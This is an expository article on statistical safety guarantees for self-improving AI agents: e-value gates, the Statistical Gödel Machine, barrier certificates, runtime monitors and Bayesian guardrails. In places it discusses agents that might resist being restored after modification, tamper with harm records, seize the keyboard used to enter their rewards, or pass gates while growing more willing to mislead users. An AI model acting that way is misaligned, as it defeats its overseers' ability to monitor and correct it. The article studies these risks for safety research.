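The stake affects how quickly the test detects an improvement. If the new version wins 62.5% of the tasks and loses the rest, the gambler's wealth typically grows by about 3% per task and reaches £20 after about 100 tasks. If it wins only 55%, the wealth tends to shrink slightly, because a fifth is too large a stake for such a small advantage. With a smaller stake, the test would eventually detect this advantage but would take longer to detect large ones.

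### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines these tests with an error budget. In its Statistical Gödel Machine, a proposer suggests a change, an evaluation program runs the old and new versions under matching random conditions, and a gate accepts or rejects the change. The gate is meant to limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. A cheap screening first eliminates unpromising proposals. Under one rule for allocating the error budget, only proposals that reach the more expensive confirmation stage use any of it.

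The first version had two weaknesses. Its main schedule allowed the k-th round an error probability proportional to 1/k, and because these probabilities have no finite sum, the designers had to fix the number of rounds in advance. The e-value test also carried the gambler's wealth over from one proposal to the next. If an improvement raised the wealth to £20, a harmful proposal could then start with that £20 and pass by breaking even on its own sample. In the simulations that Wu and colleagues added in a 2026 revision, each test starts again from £1 and has its own share of an error budget that covers an unlimited number of tests.

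The first experiments involved training image classifiers and game-playing agents. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the gate accepted one of ten proposed changes, and accuracy reportedly rose from 56.05% to 61.56%. On ImageNet-100, the gate rejected a change that seemed to help by 2.9 points in screening but did 4.0 points worse in the longer confirmation runs. In the CartPole game, where the original agent was already near the maximum score, the gate rejected all eight proposals.

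In the revision, Wu and colleagues withdraw some of these results. They now compare each CIFAR-100 run with its proper match, which gives a gain of 1.54 points; the original figure used a different baseline. They no longer count accepted changes on CIFAR-10 and the LunarLander game as certified improvements, and they treat the ImageNet-100 record as exploratory. The CIFAR-100 sample was far too small for a general guarantee. Differences in accuracy can range from −100 to 100 points, so with 30 pairs of runs and a 10% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality would require an average gain of 39 points.

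The new simulations show the budget's drawbacks more clearly. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations for each setting, comparing the budget with a rule that allows every test the same 5% chance of error. Each simulation follows an agent through 40 rounds, and some proposals help while others do nothing or cause harm.

| Size of the larger improvements | Rule | Runs with any false acceptance | Improvements accepted per run | Final gain |
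|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The budget reduces the gain very little when the improvements are large, but by about three quarters when they are small. All the changes falsely accepted under the budget made no difference. Even the simpler rule made few mistakes in 40 rounds, but at the same error rate it would almost certainly make at least one within 5,000 rounds.

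### Why strict tests run out of improvements

Small improvements become harder to confirm over time if the amount of data per test stays fixed. Wu and colleagues calculate that with at most 512 samples, their test has a 4.6% chance of confirming a gain of 0.10 at the tenth attempt and a 1.0% chance at the fortieth. Even the best possible test would have only a 14.6% chance at the tenth attempt and a 4.0% chance at the fortieth.

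They also prove that in this model the agent will eventually stop accepting changes. With N samples that each count for or against the new version, any sequence of results is at most 2ᴺ times as likely under a real improvement as under no difference. The chance of accepting the k-th proposal is therefore at most 2ᴺ times its allowed chance of error. Since the allowed chances of error have a finite sum, the expected number of acceptances is finite. For 512 samples the bound is more than 10¹⁵⁰, which is too large to indicate when the agent will stop.

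The agent can avoid this limit by using larger samples for later tests, as in the table of sample sizes. But the range of the score also limits how many detectable improvements the agent can make. If scores run from 0 to 1, at most 100 changes can each add 0.01. A billion accepted improvements would have an average gain of at most a billionth each, which no practical test could detect. Most changes in a long series of self-modifications would therefore have to leave the score unchanged, such as tidier code, and a strict test is designed to reject those. A proof can establish that a change makes no difference, as with the robot's faster sorting method, while testing can establish only that any difference is probably small.

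TRUST, a system by Gao and colleagues, relaxes the test in two ways. It allows changes that lower the score by less than a chosen amount, and it limits the expected share of accepted changes that are worse than this, rather than the chance of accepting any. Each accepted change loosens the next test, so the tests don't have to keep getting stricter. A language model allocates part of the budget to each proposal. The model can't exceed the budget, so the guarantee holds even if it allocates the budget badly.

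In experiments with two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, only 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were inferior. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 percentage points, against 4.96 for the rule that accepts any higher score. TRUST's final gain of 24.84 points was the highest of the methods compared.

This is a sensible trade for a coding assistant that people can restore to an earlier version, but it isn't a lasting guarantee. With a limit of 5%, a billion accepted changes could include 50 million bad ones, and one of those might be catastrophic. Tolerated losses can also accumulate, as Wu and colleagues point out. A hundred losses of just under 0.01 could take a score from 1 almost to 0.

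Comparing each new version with a fixed reference would prevent this. Wu and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues that compares new models with approved ones. Suppose the agent accepts a version only if its measured score is at least as high as the original agent's. If the new version's true score is lower by 0.01 or more, the chance that it passes is at most the same αₖ, so the sample sizes in the table still apply. With 95% confidence, the agent would then be less than 0.01 below its original true score after a billion accepted changes. This works only while the original agent can still run on the same tasks.

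### Reused data and changing conditions

Fresh samples are hard to obtain, so most systems reuse a fixed set of tasks, and proposals start to fit those tasks. TRUST therefore requires stronger evidence from tasks it has used before, but this method relies on an assumed limit on how much reuse inflates the scores. Wu and colleagues show that a test can also reuse a pool of tasks if it draws from the pool at random after each proposal is final. The result is then valid for the average score on the pool. An agent that memorised the answer to every task in the pool would legitimately pass this test, even if it had become worse at everything else.

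*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether the family of models an agent can reach stays statistically safe as the agent changes itself. A large enough family contains models that fit any fixed set of tasks by memorising them. An agent that keeps enlarging its family may therefore need more test data for reasons that the error budget doesn't cover.

The guarantee also applies only to the kind of tasks the samples came from, which was Yudkowsky's original objection. The first version of the Statistical Gödel Machine paper wrongly claimed that its certificates would remain valid, and only become more cautious, if results drifted or depended on one another. If results arrive in batches of 100 identical outcomes, for example, the 17,500 samples of the first test contain only 175 independent results, and Hoeffding's bound on the probability of a false acceptance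 rises from 3% to 97%. If the tasks themselves change, a certificate for the old tasks gives no bound for the new ones.

A self-improving agent is likely to change its own tasks, because people will give a more capable agent harder work and more freedom. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 system called SEA that builds on their gate and adds more of the agent's learning process. No one has proved that SEA is safe when the agent's own changes alter the distribution of tasks.

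### What the score leaves out

Suppose the test measures coding ability, and a change improves the code while making the agent slightly more willing to mislead its users. The gate will accept the change, and can accept similar ones later. The bound on false acceptances still holds, because each change did improve the score. This is the statistical form of the barnacle problem, except that here the agent can lose something people value as well as acquire something useless. The designers could add honesty to the score, but they would need a measure that improves only when the agent becomes more honest. That can be difficult even for a very specific kind of honesty, as with the false tool logs.

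Rare disasters are hard to test for even when everyone agrees on how bad they are. An agent that causes a disaster once in a million tasks has only a 1.7% chance of doing so during a test of 17,500. If a disaster counts as −1,000 on a scale where ordinary scores differ by at most 1, the range of scores becomes about a thousand times wider, and the first Hoeffding test needs about 17.5 billion samples. A test designed for rare events could use fewer. A disaster rate of one in 100,000 lowers the average score by 0.01, and ruling it out at the first test takes about 350,000 tasks without a disaster. These would have to be tasks in which a disaster could really happen, or simulations realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would in reality.

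## Supermartingale certificates in stochastic control

The Statistical Gödel Machine needs fresh trials for every change it considers. Engineers who design controllers for vehicles, robots and industrial plants can often avoid such trials because they have a mathematical model of how the system responds to its controller and to random disturbances. From this model they can sometimes derive a single guarantee that holds for the system's whole life, even though its behavior is random at every step.

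The method grew out of the study of stability. In the 1890s Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that a system settles down if some function of its state, such as its energy, always decreases. Random disturbances can push such a function up briefly, but it may still decrease on average. *Stability and positive supermartingales* (Bucy, 1965) and *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems* (Kushner, 1966) extended Lyapunov's approach to random systems. Kushner's version gives an upper bound on the probability that the function exceeds a chosen level within a given time.

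Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas applied the idea to safety in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). The user specifies where the system may start and which states are unsafe, and the method bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The bound comes from a function of the state that they called a barrier certificate. If the system's equations are polynomials, a computer can find this function by convex optimisation, for which efficient algorithms exist. In a later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, they note that the method does not require computing which states the system can reach.

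### The conditions on a certificate

A certificate V assigns a number to every state of the system. It must meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most some small number v in every starting state.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state where V is below 1, the expected value of V one step later is at most its present value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most v. The proof uses the value of V along a run, frozen once it reaches 1. By the fourth condition, this value doesn't rise in expectation before it is frozen, and it stays constant afterwards. It is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at v or less, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most v. The system can't enter an unsafe state without V reaching 1.

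Many papers scale V differently, so that it starts at 1 or less and is at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe states, where p is the required probability of safety. For p = 99%, the unsafe level is 100. The safety guarantee depends only on the ratio of the unsafe level to the starting level.

When engineers have a good model of the system, a certificate avoids the problem Fallenstein raised with the 2013 proposal, because V is an explicit formula that they can check one step at a time.

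### Two systems with the same certificate

Let x be the error of a tracking device. It starts at 0.1, and the device fails if x reaches 1 or −1. The function V = x² starts at 0.01 and equals 1 when the device fails.

Suppose that at each step the device multiplies x by 0.5 + w, where w is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The average of (0.5 + w)² is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so

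E[next V] = 0.5V

V halves on average at every step. All four conditions hold, so the chance that the device ever fails is at most 1%. If the noise follows a normal distribution, V = x⁴ also works, because its expected next value is 0.625 times its current value. This V starts at 0.0001, which lowers the bound to 0.01%. A certificate gives only an upper bound on the risk, and a better choice of V can lower that bound.

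Now suppose that the device halves x and then adds independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. This time

E[next V] = 0.25V + 0.01

When x is 0, V can only go up. The fourth condition fails for any x closer to zero than about 0.115, although V never rises by more than 0.01 per step in expectation. Engineers call a function with a limited expected rise c per step a c-martingale. To get a bound from it, choose a number of steps T and add to V an allowance of 0.01 for each step still to come. The sum is a supermartingale until step T, and it starts at 0.01 + 0.01T. Hence

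P(failure within T steps) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01T

The bound is 11% after 10 steps and reaches 100% after 99, when it no longer rules anything out. The second device therefore has only a time-limited guarantee, unlike the first, whose guarantee lasts.

*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) uses an idea of Kushner's to get tighter time-limited bounds by accounting for V's tendency to fall when it is high. For the second device, such a bound puts the chance of failure within T steps at no more than 1 − 0.99ᵀ⁺¹, which is 63% for 99 steps. If the noise is normally distributed, an exponential certificate gives a far tighter bound. The function e^(30x²) rises by at most 0.59 per step in expectation, and it must rise from about 1.35 to more than 10¹³ before the device fails. The chance of failure within a billion steps is therefore at most about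 0.005%.

A guarantee can therefore cover Yudkowsky's billion steps without being permanent. But the exponential bound depends heavily on the noise being normal. A rare fault that added 1 to x once in a million steps would make failure within a billion steps almost certain, while changing the standard deviation of the noise by only about 0.005%.

### When a lasting guarantee is possible

No choice of V can give the second device a lasting guarantee under normally distributed noise. Wherever x is, the next disturbance has at least a 10⁻²³ chance of causing failure, so the device will fail eventually. If the noise is instead a coin toss that adds either 0.1 or −0.1, x stays between −0.2 and 0.2 and the device never fails, although V = x² still gives the bound of 0.01 + 0.01T.

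Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume continuous dynamics, bounded noise and a bounded safe region that includes its boundary. They prove that the system then has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state exactly when the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. For the coin-toss device, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is such a set. For the first device, the single point x = 0 is one, because the noise is proportional to x and vanishes there. According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), one well-known kind of infinite-time guarantee requires noise that vanishes in this way.

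The theorem also leads to a practical method for when the noise distribution is unknown. Engineers first use the equations and the limits on the noise to find a robust invariant set. The system faces no further risk once it reaches this set, so they use recorded disturbances to bound the risk before then. If reaching the set takes at most 10 steps and the certificate has 20 adjustable coefficients, about 68,000 independent samples are enough to show, with 99.9999% confidence, that the system has at least a 99% chance of getting there safely.

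For a self-modifying agent, a robust invariant set would be a set of states in which no later modification could damage its values. The theorem doesn't require such a set for an agent that grows without limit, because its states don't fit in a bounded region. Such an agent's risk might keep shrinking as it grew, as in the series 0.006/k², without the agent ever becoming completely safe.

Much of the field accepts weaker guarantees. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) reports that most existing work on random systems uses c-martingales, and *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) defends time-limited guarantees by arguing that most real systems run for a known period. Steinhardt's 2013 proposal asked for a stronger guarantee than his 2012 method with the roboticist Russ Tedrake, which bounded the probability of failure over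 a finite time.

A certificate can sometimes give a lasting guarantee even if V rises temporarily. k-inductive certificates, including those in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025), relax the rule for single steps. For example, V might rise by up to 0.001 in any one step but never rise in expectation over three. Taking every third value of V then gives three supermartingales, which start at no more than 0.01, 0.011 and 0.012. The total chance of failure is at most the sum of these, or 3.3%, however long the system runs. An agent with such a certificate could accept a short period of extra risk during a modification if it was sure to bring the risk back down soon afterwards.

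### Neural certificates

A person can guess a suitable V for a system with one variable, but usually nobody can write one down when the controller is a neural network, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* to prove that a system stabilizes with probability 1. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) extended it in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* to systems that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region on the way.

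Reaching a target requires a stronger fourth condition. V must fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the system arrives. Since V can't drop below zero, the system reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1 after at most v/ε steps on average.

The method alternates between training and checking:

1. Training adjusts the controller and V until the conditions roughly hold at a sample of states.
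2. A verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks the conditions with a safety margin.
3. If the check fails somewhere, the verifier adds the states concerned to the training sample. Training resumes, and the next check uses a finer grid.
4. The loop ends with a proven bound if every check succeeds, and with the answer "unknown" if time runs out.

The safety margin covers the states between the grid points. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes. Suppose the target for the first tracking device is every x closer to zero than 0.2. Outside the target, V = x² falls by 0.5x² in expectation, which is at least 0.02. The expected fall changes by at most 0.01 when x moves by 0.01. If the grid points are 0.02 apart, every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, so an expected fall of at least 0.02 at every grid point guarantees one of at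 least 0.01 between them.

This grid needs about 80 points. A grid with 80 points along each of ten dimensions would have about 10¹⁹, so the method suits only small systems. The verifier also has to bound the expected next value of V, which has no exact formula when V is a network. It divides the noise into intervals, finds an upper limit on V for each, and adds up these limits, weighting each by the probability of its interval.

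Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and a time limit of three hours. The table gives the highest success probabilities they could verify, along with results from an earlier kind of certificate that dealt with reaching the target first and safety only afterwards.

| Task | New certificate | Earlier kind |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two variables | 93.3% | 83.4% |
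| Balancing a pendulum upright | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | none found |

These guarantees cover unlimited time, but a 7 to 10% chance of failure is far too high for an agent whose values are at stake. Higher probabilities of safety are harder to certify. A 99.9999% guarantee requires V to be a million times as large in the unsafe states as at the start, and such a steep function needs a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) addresses this by using the logarithm of V, which has to rise by only about 14. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends neural certificates to systems that change continuously instead of in steps, again with a formal check of the trained network.

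Another experiment by Žikelić and colleagues started from badly trained controllers. When they kept each controller fixed and trained only V, they found no valid certificate for any of the three tasks. When they trained the controller as well, they certified 96.7% for the linear system after four rounds and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance after three, but still found no certificate for the pendulum. This is a small working example of Steinhardt's advice to choose modifications that are easy to verify, because the loop changes the controller until a proof becomes possible.

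### Why a certificate needs a proof

Ville's inequality gives a bound for all time if V does not rise in expectation at any single step, but that condition still has to be proved for every state. Even a small error matters, because if V can rise by c per step in expectation, the probability bound over T steps grows from v to v + cT. To add no more than one percentage point over a billion steps, c must be at most 10⁻¹¹.

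Sampling can't realistically achieve that precision, because by Hoeffding's inequality it would take about 10²² samples to estimate the average change in V this accurately at a single state, if V ranges from 0 to 1. For the first tracking device, one line of algebra proves that V is not expected to rise at any state, since its expected fall is 0.5x², which is never negative. Computers can use the same argument for larger polynomial systems by rewriting the expected fall as a sum of squares. The grid check is also a proof, since it derives a claim about infinitely many states from a finite calculation and a Lipschitz constant.

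Certificates therefore combine the two approaches that Yudkowsky and Steinhardt debated. Within the model, a logical proof establishes with certainty that the expected risk doesn't rise at any step, and probability theory then bounds the total risk.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise when people verify a fixed system, because the system doesn't need to trust its own proofs. The obstacle can return if the system is an agent that will modify itself whenever it proves that V won't rise, but Fallenstein's consistency waterfall may be enough to handle this case. If a computer can calculate V and its expected next value to any accuracy, a finite calculation can find a counterexample to any false claim that V never rises. The claim therefore has the same form as "the tank never overflows", which the waterfall covers.

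### Controllers that change

An ordinary certificate applies to one controller in one environment. Self-modification changes the controller, so the old proof may no longer apply. One remedy is to prove the fourth condition for a range of controllers at once.

Suppose the controller in the first tracking device multiplies x by k + w instead of 0.5 + w and may choose a new k at every step before the noise arrives. The expected next value of V is then (k² + 0.25)V, which is no higher than V as long as k stays between −0.866 and 0.866. Within that range, the controller could rewrite its rule for choosing k any number of times, even to try to cause failure, and the chance of failure would still be at most 1%.

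Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, develop certificates of this kind, which they call demonic because the guarantee holds for every strategy the controller might follow. Their certificates can also cover an environment with unknown parameters, such as a failure rate between two limits, by treating those parameters as part of the state. The parameters must stay fixed during a run, so a certificate that depends on them does not cover an environment where they change.

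*SafeAdapt* (2026) presents a certificate for the policy parameters of a learning agent. As the agent learns new tasks, the method constrains each update so that the agent stays safe on an earlier task. The guarantee is available before the update, so the agent need not be retested afterwards. Common methods that only discourage large parameter changes offer no such guarantee. In small grid-world games, agents trained with this method stayed safe on the earlier task and still did well on the new ones.

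All these certificates require someone to fix the range of permitted changes in advance. They protect against any sequence of changes inside that range but give no guarantee about a change outside it. A self-improving agent is likely to want such changes, since a new capability often involves an action the original designers didn't list.

Another approach is to watch for signs that a certificate has stopped being valid. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that works like an e-value test, betting that the certificate function V will rise by more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm.

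They tested three ways of choosing the bets, with 50 runs for each setting. The most successful one gave more weight to what had happened in similar states:

| Change to the system | Runs with an alarm | Median delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 50 | 732 |
| Standard linear controller loses 5% of its strength | 16 | – |
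| Standard linear controller loses 20% of its strength | 50 | 2,264 |

The other two methods never detected the heating losses. None of the three detected the 5% weakening in even half of the runs, although this weakening violated the certificate at every step. A small persistent violation is hard to tell from chance, yet it can add to the risk at every step, as c does in the bound v + cT. An alarm also comes after the violation has begun, which may be too late for a self-modifying agent, because the modified agent might resist being restored.

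### The missing certificate for values

An agent's growth creates a problem even if its conduct stays within known limits, because V has to assign a number to every state and a successor may have memory, sensors or concepts that the original agent lacked. Designers can avoid this problem by making V depend only on a few quantities that keep their meaning, such as the level of water in a tank. They then have to show that V won't rise, whatever the rest of the agent does.

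Nobody knows which quantities would do this for values. The probability that the agent ever loses its values would meet all four conditions, but using it would be circular. Steinhardt gave no formula for his potential function.

The third condition is the hardest to satisfy, because V must be at least 1 in every state where the agent has lost its values. Suppose V measures how often a successor disagrees with the original agent on a fixed list of 1,000 moral questions. V is never negative, it starts at zero, and a verifier might prove that it doesn't rise in expectation. But a successor could answer all 1,000 questions as before and still act on different values, like Yudkowsky's AI that understood the difference between smiles and happiness. V would then be zero in an unsafe state, so even a correct proof would bound only the risk of disagreement on the list.

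Certificates are more useful for limiting the damage an agent can do in a particular physical system. For example, if a mechanical valve shut the inlet whenever the tank was 90% full, and the controller could not alter the valve, a certificate for the water level could remain valid through any number of changes to the controller.

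## Bayesian agents with bounds that hold for all time

Wei Dai had asked which random quantity Steinhardt's martingale would track, and Bayesian statistics offers a definite answer. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a weight, with the weights summing to 1. After every observation, it raises the weights of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. If w is the weight on the true hypothesis, then 1/w is a supermartingale, so w will probably never fall below a set fraction of its starting value, however long the agent runs.

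### Why the truth keeps its weight

Suppose the true hypothesis gives the next observation z a probability p(z). The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it averages their predictions by weight and arrives at a probability m(z). By Bayes' rule, the new weight on the truth is

w′ = w × p(z)/m(z)

The inverse therefore changes from 1/w to (1/w) × m(z)/p(z). Since z really does occur with probability p(z), the expected value of the new inverse is

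E[1/w′] = Σ p(z) × (1/w) × m(z)/p(z) = (1/w) × Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w

The sum runs over the observations that can actually occur, and the agent's probabilities for these add up to at most 1.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the agent gives equal weight to this hypothesis and to the coin being fair. Then 1/w is 2, and the agent expects heads with probability 55%. Heads would lower 1/w to about 1.83, and tails would raise it to 2.25. The average of these two values, weighted by the true probabilities of heads and tails, is exactly 2.

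The probabilities p(z) and m(z) can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. The observations don't have to be independent or come from one unchanging source. Yudkowsky's objection that a change of context breaks statistical guarantees therefore doesn't apply here, as long as the true hypothesis describes the change.

Ville's inequality, applied to 1/w, shows that w, the weight on the truth, has probability at most d of ever falling to d times its starting value. For example, if w starts at 0.01 and d is also 0.01, then w stays above 0.0001 forever with probability at least 99%.

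The agent can't calculate 1/w because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to, since the inequality holds whichever one is true. A control engineer has to find and check a certificate for each system, but here Bayes' rule guarantees one in advance.

Statisticians use the same fact to make estimates that remain valid however often they check the data. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) traces a closely related method to Herbert Robbins in 1970. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) tracks the true hypothesis's starting weight divided by its current weight. If a statistician keeps every hypothesis that still has more than 1% of its starting weight, there is at least a 99% probability that the true one is never dropped.

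The bound can be almost exact. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.01 and assigns a 1% probability to the first observation being a 1, while its only rival assigns 100%. With probability 1%, the first observation is a 1 and the true hypothesis's weight falls to about 0.000101. If the two hypotheses make the same predictions from then on, the weight stays there, because no later evidence can favor one over the other.

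In that case the agent remains almost certain of a false hypothesis forever. This doesn't make its later predictions worse, because the false hypothesis now predicts exactly what the true one does. It could still matter if the two hypotheses differ on something the agent never observes, such as whether an action harms anyone.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the bound to design an agent that avoids disasters its designers never thought to describe. The agent seeks reward, and its hypotheses are complete models of its environment. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent:

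1. ranks its models by weight and keeps the heaviest ones until they cover more than β of the total
2. finds the expected reward of each policy under whichever of these models is worst for that policy
3. follows the policy with the best worst case.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a program that the designers know to be safe. To decide whether to ask the mentor for an action, the agent randomly draws one of its models of the world and one of its models of the mentor. It asks when the mentor would do better in that world than the pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking falls towards zero.

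Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event is a kind of action in a given situation, such as opening the water tank's valve when the tank is nearly full. The argument uses an altered copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. The ratio of the two models' weights therefore stays fixed until the event. The true model probably never loses much of its weight, so the altered one probably doesn't either before the event.

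If β is close enough to 1, the altered model is always among those the agent considers, because the models it leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. Opening the valve then has a worst case of zero. The agent will do something else, or ask the mentor if everything looks equally bad. The chance that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (starting weight of the altered model)

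Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and the altered copy has a thousandth of that. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If the true model's weight rose almost to 1, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough.

Nobody has to describe the event to the agent. If the agent's models include everything within some limit on computing time and memory, they include an altered model for every event that a program within a related limit can recognise. One bound also covers many events at once, because every altered model with at least a thousandth of the true model's weight stays under consideration as long as the true model keeps enough weight. The risks therefore don't add up from event to event. Steinhardt had hoped for this kind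 of correlation between failures.

The theorem also applies to harmless events, so a sufficiently pessimistic controller would be as reluctant to try a useful new valve setting as a disastrous one, unless the mentor had tried it first. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could still do better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99% certain. But the example above needs far more than 99% pessimism, and an agent that pessimistic would act on fewer of those patterns.

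Even so, the agent can improve on its mentor's choices. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice the reward of the other. Cohen and Hutter prove that for any β, the agent will in the long run choose the better action more than half the time.

This example also shows a gap in the guarantee. Suppose the event is that an observer becomes 99% sure the choices don't come from a fair coin. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that sure. With the agent in charge, the observer is certain to, and the safety theorem implies that a very pessimistic agent will probably leave the final step to the mentor. The agent can therefore bring about a situation in which the mentor breaks a precedent, without ever breaking it itself.

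### A bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the supermartingale to a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's actions when they seem too dangerous. Each hypothesis gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail could take a weighted average of these probabilities, but a true hypothesis with little weight would then have little influence on the result. Because nobody knows which hypothesis is true, a guardrail that offers a guarantee has to use the highest probability of harm given by any credible hypothesis.

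Their simplest bound takes one line to derive. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by its probability of harm, and let M be the largest product. For the true hypothesis, w times the true probability of harm is at most M. Since w stays above d times its starting value w₀ with probability at least 1 − d,

true probability of harm ≤ M / (d × w₀)

If w₀ and d are both 0.01, the guardrail's bound is M divided by 0.0001. When M is 0.001, the bound is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

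A better guardrail first discards the least credible hypotheses and then uses the highest probability of harm under any that remain. It discards a hypothesis if its weight is less than a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all the heavier ones. If α is below d × w₀, then with probability at least 1 − d the true hypothesis is never discarded. Bengio and colleagues adapted this result from a 2022 paper on imitation learning by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda.

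Suppose the guardrail is judging whether to let the controller open the valve, with α = 0.00009:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge is accurate | 90% | 0.1% |
| The gauge reads slightly low | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| The gauge has stuck | 0.1% | 30% |

The weighted average is 0.14%, so a guardrail that applied a 1% limit to this average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail keeps all three hypotheses, calculates 30% and blocks the action.

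If observations are independent and come from one unchanging source, the weight on the true hypothesis approaches 1. After enough observations, the guardrail can safely use the single hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm. However, the theorem gives no way to tell when there are enough observations.

Even if the guardrail's estimates stay accurate forever, the agent may not stay safe, because the risks that the guardrail permits accumulate. If the limit is 10% per action, 25 actions at the limit have about a 93% chance of causing harm. A lasting guarantee therefore also needs an error budget that caps the total permitted risk. If all the permitted risks add up to less than 1%, the total chance of harm is below 2%, including the 1% chance that the guardrail wrongly discards the true hypothesis.

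Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The average payout of each lever depends on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 hypotheses with equal starting weights. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each experimental setting.

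A guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent died often. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as averaging over the hypotheses, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the theorem's 99% guarantee requires an α below 0.00001, which is so small that the agent can hardly act.

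In separate runs without blocking, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of explosion, and its good overall record came from the safer actions.

### Harm that nobody records

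A guardrail learns about harm from records that an agent might tamper with. One hypothesis might correctly predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so evidence can't distinguish them. Once the records become inaccurate, the data match the second hypothesis, and the first tends to lose posterior probability.

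Bengio and colleagues point out that if α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both hypotheses until the first failure. If tampering is a harm under the correct hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but it may be too late to block a second.

Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that might take over the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. One model equates reward with the number typed, and another with the operators' satisfaction. A pessimistic agent that considers both would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter stress that the argument is informal and that people should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

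### When the truth is missing or the computation is too large

If an agent initially gives the true hypothesis zero weight, no evidence can raise that weight, and the agent's beliefs may never settle. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, both false. Suppose the first is that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the second is that it lands heads 40% of the time. When heads lead tails by twelve, the agent is over 99% sure of the first hypothesis, and when tails lead by twelve, it is equally sure of the second. A fair coin will produce both leads infinitely often, so the agent will keep switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and in the other.

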